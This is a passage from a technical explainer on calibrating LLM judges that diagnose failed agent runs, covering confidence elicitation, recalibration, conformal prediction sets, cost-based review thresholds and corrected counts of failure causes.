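Accuracy hardly changed, so the gain was in the probabilities. The "none of the above" option mattered most for a weaker model. When Wang and colleagues removed it, the ECE of Qwen3-4B on open questions rose from 0.33 to 0.50, while that of GPT-4.1 rose only from 0.100 to 0.126. A diagnostic judge also needs this option, because the true cause may not be among its candidates. For the refund run, it could assign 50% to the old policy, 35% to the unread page and 15% to "other".

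Probabilities that add up to 100% can still be badly calibrated. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out that a model can reach that total by arithmetic alone. It proposes asking the model about each alternative separately and then rescaling the answers. For example, a judge that must name a single cause might give 90% to step 3, 80% to step 5 and 70% to step 8 when asked about each separately. The total of 240% is a sign that the judge will accept nearly any suggestion, and rescaling lowers step 3 to 37.5%. The method suits only questions with one answer. If the judge may name several causes, 90% for step 3 and 80% for step 5 are compatible.

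Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked 15 model configurations for either one probability or five weighted estimates. With five estimates, the share of answers at exactly 0% or 100% fell by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. The questions had no known true probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether fewer extreme answers meant better calibration.

### Why consistent answers can be consistently wrong

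A team can also run the judge ten times and use the share of matching diagnoses as the judge's confidence. The runs differ only in the random choices the model makes while writing, so any mistake that comes from the log, the prompt or the model's training will recur. If the refund agent's claim about a duplicate entry misleads the judge once, it will probably do so in most of the ten runs. If nine of the ten diagnoses blame only the old policy, the judge would probably say the same thing again, but this agreement is not evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

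More reasoning can strengthen this effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 answers on five benchmarks from the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Models also tended to assign higher probabilities to their correct answers when reasoning was off, but to their wrong answers when it was on. A team that changes its judge's reasoning setting should therefore recalibrate the judge.

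Agreement still gives some indication of whether an answer is right. Its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.61 to 0.85 in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026). *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive correlation between agreement and correctness in all 12 combinations it tested, but none exceeded 0.6. For two of its models, about half of the majority answers were wrong even when at least 80% of the samples agreed. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to review a diagnosis, but skipping review because the samples agree is risky. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites research in which consistency-based detectors did worse than chance on errors that a model repeats, which is expected because these detectors treat consistent answers as safe.

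Asking different models removes only some of the shared mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops. The correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The 21 judges provided about 2.6 independent votes, by the formula for effective votes that Kohli used. A second prompt for the same model therefore adds less than a model from another family. Agreement among nine out of ten judges also does not make a diagnosis 90% likely.

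### Checking the evidence behind a diagnosis

Before most of this research, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PACE-LM*, estimated confidence in diagnoses of cloud service failures. GPT-4 named the correct root cause in 43.4% of incidents, and engineers could not easily spot its wrong answers. Its developer did not disclose the probabilities behind its words, so the researchers used a separate model to rate each diagnosis in two stages:

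1. The rating model reads similar past incidents with known causes, and judges whether they provide enough evidence to assess the current incident.
2. It rates the proposed cause against those incidents.

An optimisation step then combines the two ratings into one probability, which the researchers reported was well calibrated on their incidents. Keeping the stages separate is still useful, because a low first rating indicates that there is too little evidence to assess any diagnosis, while a low second rating counts against the proposed cause.

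Such checks are still needed with better models, because *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) found that current models still invent plausible causes for cloud incidents. In one case, users could not upload files because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. The model attributed the failure to a generic "backend service, API, or database" issue, but its answer scored well on measures of shared wording because it described the symptom correctly. Confidence calibrated against such scores would predict similar wording rather than a correct diagnosis.

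Henry and colleagues tried to replace the model's opinion of itself with a calculated score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnosed each capture in three runs with different instructions, and Llama 3.3 70B gave a second opinion. The score combined four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

score = 0.75 × (0.4 × evidence + 0.3 × same packets + 0.3 × same verdict) + 0.25 × second opinion

- Evidence is the share of cited packets that exist in the capture, multiplied by the share of evidence items that the model marked as supporting its verdict.
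- "Same packets" is the average overlap between the packets that the three runs considered decisive.
- "Same verdict" is the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.
- The second opinion counts for more the closer Llama came to the same verdict and packets.

Scores ranged from 0.075 to 0.625, a far wider spread than the model's stated confidence, but they predicted errors no better. Diagnoses chosen by majority vote among the Claude runs were wrong 25% of the time, and the scores predicted those errors with an AUROC of 0.55. The main reason for the poor prediction was that the score also rose when runs agreed on a wrong verdict. Every capture contained a confirmed fault, yet the majority vote was "no issue found" or "insufficient evidence" in half the cases.

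In the full system, Claude Opus 4.1 compared all the draft diagnoses with the capture and wrote a final one. Only 4 of 100 final diagnoses were wrong, and the score's AUROC for them was 0.41, which is indistinguishable from chance with so few errors. The score also measured how much the drafts agreed, which may not reflect the quality of a diagnosis that another model wrote after checking them. Henry and colleagues suggest that a low score marks a difficult capture, but confirming this would require an independent measure of difficulty. They counted a diagnosis as correct based on the packets it cited, not the cause it named.

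The scale was arbitrary as well. Henry and colleagues proposed accepting diagnoses automatically from a score of 0.70, but no case scored that high, so the rule would have sent every capture to a person. Conversely, the refund run would get a perfect score of 1.0 if both models blamed only the old policy every time and quoted the same genuine lines, even though that diagnosis misses half of the cause. A team can use such a score as an input, but it needs labelled runs to find out what probability the score corresponds to.

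### Reading the judge's internal activations

When a team runs an open-weight model itself, it can also estimate confidence from the model's internal activations. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of the activations, to predict whether a judge's verdict was correct. Training minimised the Brier score and used a dataset of about 23,000 judged pairs, split into training and test portions. For a judge based on Llama 70B, the ECE was:

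| Source of confidence | Same dataset as training | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated by the judge | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Agreement across ten samples | 0.208 | 0.243 | 0.052 |
| Linear probe | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

The probe needed about a tenth of the computation of repeated sampling. It came last on RewardBench, an easier benchmark where the judge was usually right. High stated confidence happened to match the judge's accuracy there, while the probe's probabilities were too low. A few hundred labelled failures are also far fewer examples than these results relied on.

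Probes that locate the faulty step usually rank the steps rather than give each one a probability. Zheng and colleagues trained theirs on every step of the Who&When runs and weighted the rare faulty steps more heavily to balance the many sound ones. That is reasonable for picking the highest-scoring step, but it inflates the scores. A step no more suspicious than average would score around 50%, so the scores for a 12-step run could add up to 600%.

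Later steps can also look more suspicious than the original mistake because they inherit it. In the refund run, issuing $20 at step 8 is more obviously wrong than opening a policy at step 3. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) corrects for this by using the model's attention patterns to estimate which steps depend on which, then reassigning suspicion from later steps to the earlier ones they depend on. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) needs no access to activations. It compares each step with successful attempts at the same task and gives low confidence to steps that don't fit them. An unusual but sound step would also score low, so these confidence scores need calibrating as well.

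### Recalibrating with few labels

Once a team has some labelled runs, it can learn a formula that converts the judge's stated confidence into a more accurate probability. Temperature scaling does this with a single parameter, T:

new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Setting T = 2 lowers the odds to about 4.4 to 1, or 81%. The team chooses the T that makes the labelled outcomes most likely.

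Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so it is hard to overfit, but it can't lower a confidence from above 50% to below 50%. If a judge is right in only 40% of the runs where it states 95% confidence, temperature scaling can lower the 95% only to just over 50%. This limit matters because diagnostic judges are often wrong more than half the time. Platt scaling can go below 50% because it also multiplies the odds by a constant, which adds a second parameter. When the judge spreads 100% over several causes, temperature scaling can lower any of them below 50%, but a cause at exactly 0% stays there. The prompt should therefore require the judge to give "other" at least a small probability.

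Isotonic regression assumes only that the judge's true accuracy never falls as its stated confidence rises. Suppose the judge is right in 6 of 10 runs where it states 70%, but in only 4 of 10 where it states 80%. Isotonic regression merges the two groups and assigns 50% to both. It can correct almost any pattern of overconfidence, but with few labels it also fits random noise in the sample.

These recalibration methods cannot separate diagnoses that received the same confidence. If 71% of the values are 0.95, recalibration moves them all to the same new number. That number may be right on average, but the team still won't know which of those diagnoses to check. The team should try to get more informative confidence values before recalibrating them, and should test the recalibration on labels it did not use for fitting.

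### Moving to new kinds of runs

Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction still works on a new kind of task. Their audit, published in September 2026, covers 1,176 transfers, with 13 judges and eight kinds of task, from mathematics to summarisation. The judges gave the probability that an answer was correct. Each transfer tested a correction on a different kind of task from the one that had supplied its labels. For comparison, Afrin and Shihab also fitted corrections on 16 labels from the new task. The main set of 448 transfers gave these results:

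| Labels used for the correction | Method | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One other task | Platt scaling | −0.05 | 34% |
| One other task | Isotonic regression | −0.08 | 33% |
| One other task | Temperature scaling | −0.15 | 13% |
| All other tasks | Temperature scaling | −0.16 | 17% |
| 16 from the new task | Platt scaling | −0.14 | 12% |
| 16 from the new task | Temperature scaling | −0.17 | 9% |

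Afrin and Shihab emphasise the contrast between 9% and 34%, but the first figure is for temperature scaling with new labels and the second is for Platt scaling without them. New labels reduced the harm from temperature scaling only from 13% to 9%, and the uncertainty intervals overlap widely. The results show more clearly that the more flexible methods transferred badly. New labels helped Platt scaling much more, reducing its harm from 34% to 12%.

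Even the best option left the judges poorly calibrated. Their average ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.25, though part of the remaining error was noise because each test used only 24 items. The audit concerned answers rather than diagnoses, but a team whose agent starts a new kind of task can reasonably begin by labelling at least 16 of the new failures and fitting a temperature.

The labels are hard to do without. Comparing the judge's accuracy on the two tasks is a poor way to predict the harm from Platt scaling, since the difference in accuracy had a correlation of only 0.25 with that harm, and 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. Suppose a judge states 25% confidence for half of its cases and 75% for the rest, and is right that often in each half. On a new task, it could be right in 75% of the cases where it states 25%, and in 25% of those where it states 75%. Its accuracy would still be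 50%, even though it is now right less often when it states higher confidence.

Recalibration also changes which diagnoses pass a fixed threshold. In one test, a rule accepted any judgement with at least 50% confidence. After Platt scaling on the other tasks, the share it accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average loss from its decisions rose from 0.51 to 0.73. A team that recalibrates its judge should reset the threshold based on the harm a wrong repair does and the effort a human review takes.

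### Calibration within subgroups

A judge can be calibrated overall and still be miscalibrated on particular kinds of runs. Suppose diagnoses with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time overall, but 85% of the time on short runs and 55% on long ones. A team that used confidence to decide which runs to review would then review too many short runs and too few long ones. Multicalibration corrects this by making the probabilities match the outcomes within many groups at once, even when the groups overlap.

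*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (October 2026) applied multicalibration to judges that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The method looks for patterns in the judge's errors using the judge's stated confidence and a numerical representation of the two answers, so researchers don't have to specify which groups to check. Across five datasets, it reduced the largest calibration error among groups by a median of 64% when the groups were defined by answer order, 60% when they were defined by relative length, and 46% when they were defined by whether an answer came from the judge's own model family. Accuracy also rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. When the researchers did specify the groups, the remaining error for length fell by about another third.

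The method works best with a lot of data. The remaining error for answer order was 2.8% on the largest dataset, which had about 74,000 comparisons, and 13.4% on the smallest, which had 709. Rare groups are the hardest to correct. The study covers only choices between two answers.

For a diagnostic judge, useful groups would include long and short runs, each common cause, and runs by agents built on the judge's own model family. With 200 labelled failures, a team can check two or three large groups chosen in advance. A cause that appears in ten of those runs is too rare for a separate correction, because if the judge is right in five of the ten, its true success rate for that cause could be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

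## Returning a set of candidate steps, or no diagnosis

When a judge isn't very confident in any single step, it can return a short list of candidates or decline to name any. It needs a rule for how long the list should be or when to decline. Conformal prediction provides a rule for the list, and its guarantee holds even if the judge's probabilities are badly calibrated.

### How conformal prediction chooses the steps

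A prediction set is a set of candidate steps that contains the labelled step with a chosen probability, called the coverage. A team builds one as follows:

1. Collect n failed runs with reference labels that nobody used to adjust the judge. These are the calibration runs.
2. Have the judge score every step, with lower scores for more suspicious steps. A simple choice is 1 minus the judge's probability for the step.
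3. Note the score of the labelled step in each calibration run, and sort these n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose α, the share of misses to allow. The threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new failure, return every step that scores at or below the threshold.

Suppose the shop has 19 labelled failures and wants 80% coverage, so α is 0.2. Since 20 × 0.8 = 16, the threshold is the 16th smallest score. If the judge gave the labelled step a probability of 15% in the run with that score, the threshold is 0.85, and each set will contain every step with a probability of at least 15%. On the refund run, the judge might give 50% to step 3, 20% to step 5, 18% to step 8, 7% to step 10 and the remaining 5% across the other steps. It would return steps 3, 5 and 8.

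The guarantee comes from ranking the score of the new run's labelled step among the scores of all 20 runs. Nobody knows this score yet, but if the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th (ignoring ties). The set contains the labelled step whenever its score is among the lowest 16, which has a probability of 16/20, or 80%.

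This argument holds even if the judge is poor. A poor judge gives the labelled steps worse scores, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger.

The 80% coverage is an average over all the calibration samples the shop might have drawn. With only 19 runs, its threshold could easily cover anywhere from 64% to 92% of future failures. Higher coverage needs more labeled runs. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19, and with fewer, the only set that keeps the guarantee is every step in the run.

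### Keeping the candidates together

Steps 3, 5 and 8 are scattered, and on a long run the steps in a set could be spread across dozens of places. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, developed methods that return one unbroken stretch of steps instead. They argue that a person can debug several consecutive steps much more easily than a scattered set. An automatic system can also restart the agent from the first step of the stretch.

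- Left filtering removes steps from the start of the run and keeps the rest.
- Right filtering removes steps from the end.
- Two-way filtering does both and keeps only the steps that survive both filters.

A language model first scores each step for how likely it is to contain the decisive error, this time with higher scores for more suspicious steps. Right filtering starts at step 1 and adds steps to the set until the next one would push the total of their scores, divided by the length of the run, over the threshold. Each calibration run's score is the same total, taken from step 1 through the labelled step. The threshold then comes from the same formula as before, so the same guarantee applies.

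If left filtering kept steps 3 to 12 of the refund run and right filtering kept steps 1 to 5, two-way filtering would return steps 3 to 5, which contain both of the original mistakes.

### How much is left to read

Feng and colleagues measured coverage and the removal rate, which is the average share of a run that falls outside the set. Over 1,000 random splits into calibration and test runs, coverage met its target. But with 80% coverage on Who&When, left filtering removed only 12% of a run, two-way filtering removed 19% to 22%, and right filtering removed 30% to 31%. Even with right filtering, an engineer with a 52-step log would still have about 36 steps to read.

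The poor results are partly due to a weak scorer. Feng and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, which picked the faulty step in 11.0% of their synthetic runs, slightly less often than random guessing (11.8%). Its prompt included the correct answer to the task, which a team diagnosing real failures may not have. Giving the model several reviewing roles raised its accuracy to 16.4%. A current model would probably do better.

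Who&When has too few runs to train a specialised scorer, so Feng and colleagues created more failures by telling agents to make a mistake at a chosen step of a maths problem. They fine-tuned a small model on 4,000 of these runs, and it picked the faulty step 73% of the time. The table shows removal rates at 80% coverage for DyLAN, one of the two agent systems. "Ordinary" means conformal prediction that can return steps that aren't consecutive.

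| Where the errors fall | Ordinary, GPT-4o mini | Ordinary, fine-tuned | Best-suited filter, GPT-4o mini | Best-suited filter, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly early | 21% | 78% | 64% (right) | 65% (right) |
| Mostly in the middle | 18% | 66% | 59% (two-way) | 63% (two-way) |
| Mostly late | 16% | 34% | 53% (left) | 52% (left) |

The better scorer made ordinary sets much shorter but hardly changed the filtered ones. Feng and colleagues present this as an advantage, because filtering works with a cheap scorer as long as the team picks the direction that suits its errors. The result also suggests that filtering relies mainly on where errors usually fall. If a scorer gave every step the same score, right filtering would keep the same opening fraction of every run. If errors were spread evenly along the run, keeping the first 80% of steps would give 80% coverage and remove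 20% of the steps. On the harder maths problems, where the injected errors were spread over the whole run, right filtering removed 19% to 20% of steps for the other agent system, whichever scorer it used.

A team should therefore compare its filter with a fixed fraction of the run, much as Naagarajan and Streif compare judges with fixed positions. A team with an accurate judge should also try ordinary sets, which were shorter than the filtered sets when errors came early. A filtered set is convenient because it is one unbroken stretch, but it can contain more steps to read.

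Feng and colleagues also tested whether the sets help an agent recover. They restarted 100 failed runs of each kind from either the first step in the set or the most suspicious step, and showed the agent its earlier attempt.

| Where the errors fall | Most suspicious step | Ordinary set | Left filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly early | 76% succeeded | 73% | 77% |
| Mostly in the middle | 67% | 59% | 68% |
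| Mostly late | 71% | 70% | 75% |

Left filtering did best each time, but its lead over using the most suspicious step was within one standard deviation. On runs with early errors, it also made the agent redo 90% of the steps, which is close to starting over. The test didn't compare left filtering with complete restarts, so it's unclear how much locating the error contributed.

### What the guarantee leaves out

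The 80% is an average over all failures, so coverage, like calibration, can be higher on short runs and lower on long ones. A one-step set doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of being right, because runs that produce small sets may be easier or harder than average.

Label errors also affect coverage, because it measures how often the set contains the labelled step, which may not be the true cause. If 10% of the labels are wrong, sets with 80% coverage might contain the true cause only 70% of the time.

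The method assumes each run has a single decisive error. If the refund run's label is step 3, a set with steps 3 and 4 counts as a success even though it omits the unread page. Feng and colleagues suggest extending the guarantee to the share of a run's errors that the set contains, which would suit this run better.

Finally, the calibration runs and new runs must be exchangeable. A new model, a redesigned order tool or a different mix of tickets can break exchangeability, and so can adjusting the judge's prompt on the calibration runs. Small changes may do little harm. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, set thresholds for judges that use web search, then repeated the searches about three months later. Many pages had changed, but error rates stayed below their targets. But the judges and questions were the same, so this was a milder change than replacing the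 agent.

### Calibrating on successful runs

Labeling failures takes a lot of work, while successful runs are plentiful. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* describes OAT, a method that learns only from successful runs. It models how an agent's internal representations normally change from step to step, then gives each step of a failed run an anomaly score. The threshold for these scores also comes from conformal prediction, but it is calibrated on the scores of ordinary steps in successful runs.

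OAT therefore has a different guarantee, which limits how many normal steps it flags but doesn't ensure that it flags the cause. With α at 0.2, it should flag no more than about 20% of normal steps, provided that they resemble those in the calibration runs.

| | Same kind of task as in training | Who&When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures where OAT flagged a labelled step | 57% | 33% |
| Flagged steps that were labelled | 44% | 18% |
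| Failures where GPT-5 named a labelled step | 25% | 28% |

OAT beat GPT-5 after training on about 80 successful runs, so it can help decide where to look first without much training data. But according to the paper, an unusual step didn't necessarily cause the failure, and the step that did may look normal. For example, if the refund agent opens the first policy in the search results in every run, and that policy is usually the current one, step 3 will look normal even when the policy is outdated.

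### When the log fits more than one cause

Sometimes no set is short enough to be useful, because the log doesn't contain the answer. Suppose the shop's log recorded only the $20 refund and not the policy or the orders behind it. The agent could have paid 10% of $200, as it did, or 20% of $100 after overlooking the first two orders. The judge should then report that the evidence is insufficient.

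Models differ greatly in whether they abstain when a log doesn't show which step caused the failure. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated pairs of failed runs in which the fault entered at different steps, then hid enough of each log to make the two identical, so that no single answer was supported. They instructed the models to abstain in such cases. In a second prompt, they asked the models to rule out the alternatives before naming a step.

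| Model | Named one step anyway, basic prompt | Named one step anyway, second prompt | Abstained needlessly, basic prompt | Abstained needlessly, second prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

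The last two columns come from versions of the logs that did identify the origin. The second prompt helped three models, although GPT-5.6 Sol then declined a third of the cases it could have answered. When Zhu and Pu hid much more of the log, every model stopped singling out one step. The risky logs are detailed but lack the information needed to identify the origin.

Better logging helps more than a better prompt here. When Zhu and Pu removed only the record of what the agent had selected, all five models' step accuracy fell to zero, though the models could still detect that a run had failed. The runs were synthetic and had one main kind of fault, but the result is still a reason for the shop to record which version of the policy the agent opened.

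### Choosing a threshold from the costs

More often, the log contains enough evidence but the judge is unsure how to read it. The team then has to decide how much confidence is enough to act without an expert. A risk-coverage curve shows the options. For each possible confidence threshold, it plots the error rate among the accepted diagnoses against the share of runs accepted. ("Coverage" here means that share, not the chance that a set contains the labelled step.)

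The best point on the curve depends on what mistakes cost. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes the classic rule, from 1970, under which a system answers only if the expected cost of an error is lower than the cost of abstaining. Later work on deferring to experts adds that the expert can also be wrong. For a diagnosis with a probability p of being right, the rule is to accept it without review if:

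(1 − p) × cost of a wrong repair < cost of a review + expert's error rate × cost of a wrong repair

Suppose a wrong repair costs the shop $200, a review costs $30, and the expert is wrong 10% of the time. Sending a run to the expert costs $30 + 0.1 × $200 = $50 on average. If p is the probability that the diagnosis is correct, the shop should accept it when (1 − p) × $200 is less than $50, or when p is above 75%.

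To check this, suppose the judge diagnoses 100 failures with calibrated confidence: 40 at 95%, 30 at 80%, 20 at 60% and 10 at 30%.

| Diagnoses accepted | Runs accepted | Wrong | Cost of wrong repairs | Cost of sending the rest to the expert | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 95% confidence | 40 | 2 (5%) | $400 | $3,000 | $3,400 |
| 80% and above | 70 | 8 (11%) | $1,600 | $1,500 | $3,100 |
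| 60% and above | 90 | 16 (18%) | $3,200 | $500 | $3,700 |
| All | 100 | 23 (23%) | $4,600 | $0 | $4,600 |

Accepting everything at 80% or above is cheapest, as the rule predicts. If the shop had assumed that its expert was never wrong, it would have set the threshold at 85% and its total cost would have been $3,400. The first and last rows also matter because a threshold is worth having only if it beats both reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) focuses on this comparison.

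The threshold also depends on the cost of a wrong repair. If wrongly archiving a policy costs $20, the shop should never pay $30 to have someone check first.

This calculation works only if the confidence is calibrated. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), one baseline accepted every judgement for which GPT-4's uncalibrated confidence was above 85%. The target was 85% agreement with humans. On two of four datasets, the baseline missed that target in all 1,000 random splits.

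Badshah and colleagues instead set the threshold from labelled cases. For each candidate threshold, they count the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, then calculate an upper limit on the true error rate with 95% confidence. They choose the threshold that accepts the most cases while keeping this limit below the target. The limit can be far above the observed error rate. In the refund example, 2 errors among 40 diagnoses is 5%, but the upper limit is about 15%. To show that the true rate is below 5%, the shop would need at least 59 accepted diagnoses with no errors. Trying many thresholds on the same labels weakens the guarantee, so Badshah and colleagues also provide a stricter version that corrects for the search.

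In their results, the number of accepted cases falls quickly as the target gets stricter. The judge in this table, Qwen3-14B, decided whether another model's answers to factual questions were correct.

| Highest error rate allowed | Verdicts accepted, TriviaQA | Verdicts accepted, HotpotQA (harder) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 21% | 2% |
| 10% | 78% | 26% |
| 15% | 98% | 64% |
| 20% | 100% | 86% |

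Diagnosing failures is harder than checking facts, so a team that insists on 5% may end up reviewing nearly every run.

### Passing cases to a person

A judge can gather more evidence on an uncertain case before sending it to an expert. In Badshah and colleagues' system, the judge searches the web and tries again, with a separate threshold for the second attempt. With 20% errors allowed, this raised the share of HotpotQA verdicts that Qwen3-14B could settle from 35% to 86%. For the refund agent, the judge could open page 2 of the order list or replay a suggested repair, then send a person only the cases that remain uncertain.

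The size of a prediction set can also determine who handles a case. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives the example of escalating any case whose set doesn't contain exactly one candidate. It notes that this is different from the error rate, since a set with one candidate can still be wrong. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), several models debated questions and agreed on a wrong answer in 586 cases. Sets with a 95% coverage target contained more than one answer in 82% of these cases, so the rule would have escalated them, but the other 18% would have passed without review.

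Unlike a bare refusal, a set also gives the reviewer somewhere to start. But at 80% coverage, one set in five omits the labelled step, so the reviewer needs access to the whole log and permission to choose a step outside the set.

Experts' time is best used on cases where their review can change the result. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that two cases can carry the same risk when intervening would help in only one. For example, if the log never recorded which policy the agent opened, an expert will be no more able than the judge to diagnose the failure.

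The team should also send the expert a small random sample of the diagnoses it accepts automatically. Without the expert's labels, the team can't tell whether the error rate is still below the target, and a change to the agent could invalidate the threshold unnoticed.

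## Correcting counts of causes across many failures

Teams often add up diagnoses and report totals, such as "48% of failures are planning errors". A total can seem safer than a single diagnosis because mistakes can cancel out, but they do so only if the judge moves about as many failures out of a category as into it. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) used automatic rules to sort failed runs into seven kinds. For the five kinds that language models could check, the rules matched the models' majority label 77% of the time, so the paper uses its labels to compare totals and not to interpret single runs. Some prompts make it unlikely that mistakes will balance. *CocoaBench* (2026) instructs its judge to include any category that partially matches, which pushes counts up.

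### How 30% becomes 48%

Suppose that every failure of an agent has one cause, either a planning error or a tool error, and that 30% are planning errors. The judge recognises 90% of the planning errors and mislabels 30% of the tool errors as planning. It therefore reports:

0.9 × 30% + 0.3 × 70% = 27% + 21% = 48%

This judge is right in 76% of runs, but it overcounts planning errors by more than half. In 21% of all failures, it diagnoses a planning error when the cause was something else, and in 3% it misses a planning error. Diagnosing more runs doesn't correct the overcount, because the judge keeps making the same mistakes.

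The total also understates progress. If engineers cut the true share of planning errors from 30% to 15%, the judge's figure would fall only from 48% to 39%.

A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening undoes the distortion:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (recognition rate − false-positive rate)

In this example, the corrected share is (0.48 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.30. The formula corrects only the total and doesn't show which diagnoses were wrong.

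Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for LLM judges, with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the two rates. Both rates are estimated from labelled runs, and dividing by 0.60 magnifies any error in them. With 100 labelled runs of each kind, the corrected 30% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, even if the judge has diagnosed an unlimited number of failures. Lee and colleagues say about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected share in their example is zero, so the half of the interval below zero is cut off. The planning example would need about 950 labels for an interval that narrow.

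Experts could get a more precise estimate without the judge by labelling 200 random failures and counting the planning errors, which would give a margin of error of about 6 points. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, when half of the failures are planning errors, the corrected total is more precise than a plain count only if the judge is right at least 85% of the time on planning errors and on other failures alike. None of the seven judges Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

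### Several causes

With more than two causes, the two rates become a confusion matrix, which records how often the judge gives each label to each true cause. Suppose the tool errors are of two kinds:

| True cause | Share of failures | Labelled "planning" | Labelled "wrong call" | Labelled "misread result" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning error | 30% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong tool call | 40% | 30% | 60% | 10% |
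| Misread tool result | 30% | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| **Judge's total** | | 48% | 28.5% | 23.5% |

Each total is a weighted sum of the column above it. For "wrong call", the total is 0.05 × 30% + 0.6 × 40% + 0.1 × 30% = 28.5%. In matrix notation, q = Mᵀp, where p is the true shares, M is the error rates and q is the judge's totals. A team knows q, estimates M from labelled runs and solves for p, which here gives back 30%, 40% and 30%.

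The solution becomes unstable when the judge confuses two causes. Suppose it gives each kind of tool error the right label 40% of the time and the other kind's label 30% of the time. It then reports 26.5% wrong calls and 25.5% misread results, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to one point, and the correction has to multiply that gap by ten. If random variation moves one point from wrong calls to misread results, the corrected shares change from 40% wrong calls and 30% misread results to 30% and 40%. With the judge in the table, the same shift would give 38% and 32%.

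A small labelled sample makes the problem worse. With 20 labelled runs of each kind, the rates of 40% and 30% correspond to 8 and 6 runs. If the sample happened to contain 7 and 7, both estimated rates would be 35%. The judge's output would then appear not to distinguish the two causes, and the equations would have no unique solution.

The number of error rates also grows quickly, from 6 for three causes to 132 for twelve. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 items in six categories and used 200 labels to estimate the matrix. In one category with 250 items, the judge counted 312 on average and the correction gave 264, but the corrected counts had about five times the standard error. In another with 300 items, the judge counted 322 and the correction gave 280, which is hardly closer.

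When two causes are hard to tell apart, a team can report their total. In the example, the combined share of tool errors stays at 70% no matter how the judge divides them. The team can still keep separate labels for repairing individual failures.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that doesn't need a confusion matrix. Experts label a random sample of the failures that the judge has diagnosed. The team measures how far the judge's total is off in that sample, then subtracts the difference from its total for the other failures:

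corrected share = judge's share elsewhere − (judge's share in sample − experts' share in sample)

Suppose the judge attributes 48% of 2,000 failures to planning errors. In a separate random sample of 200 failures, the judge attributes 50% to planning errors and the experts attribute 33%. The judge's figure for the sample is 17 percentage points too high, so the corrected share for the 2,000 failures is 48% − 17% = 31%.

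A team can repeat this for each cause. It can also count a run under more than one cause, so the refund run would count toward both the outdated policy and the unread page.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

corrected share = experts' share in sample + λ × (judge's share elsewhere − judge's share in sample)

With λ at 1, this is the original method. With λ at 0, it ignores the judge. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the experts', and is about 0.46 in the planning example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods mathematically and in simulations. Their variance formulas give the following margins for 2,000 judged failures and a random sample of 200 expert labels:

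| Method | Expected result | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's total, uncorrected | 48% | ±2 points |
| Confusion-matrix correction | 30% | ±10 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 30% | ±7 points |
| Experts' labels alone | 30% | ±6 points |
| PPI++ | 30% | ±5 points |

The uncorrected total has the narrowest margin and is the only one that is wrong. PPI++ improves precision only modestly, because the judge's 2,000 diagnoses add about as much precision as 76 more expert labels would. If the judge were right 95% of the time on each cause, its diagnoses would add as much as about 490 more expert labels.

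### Verbal autopsy

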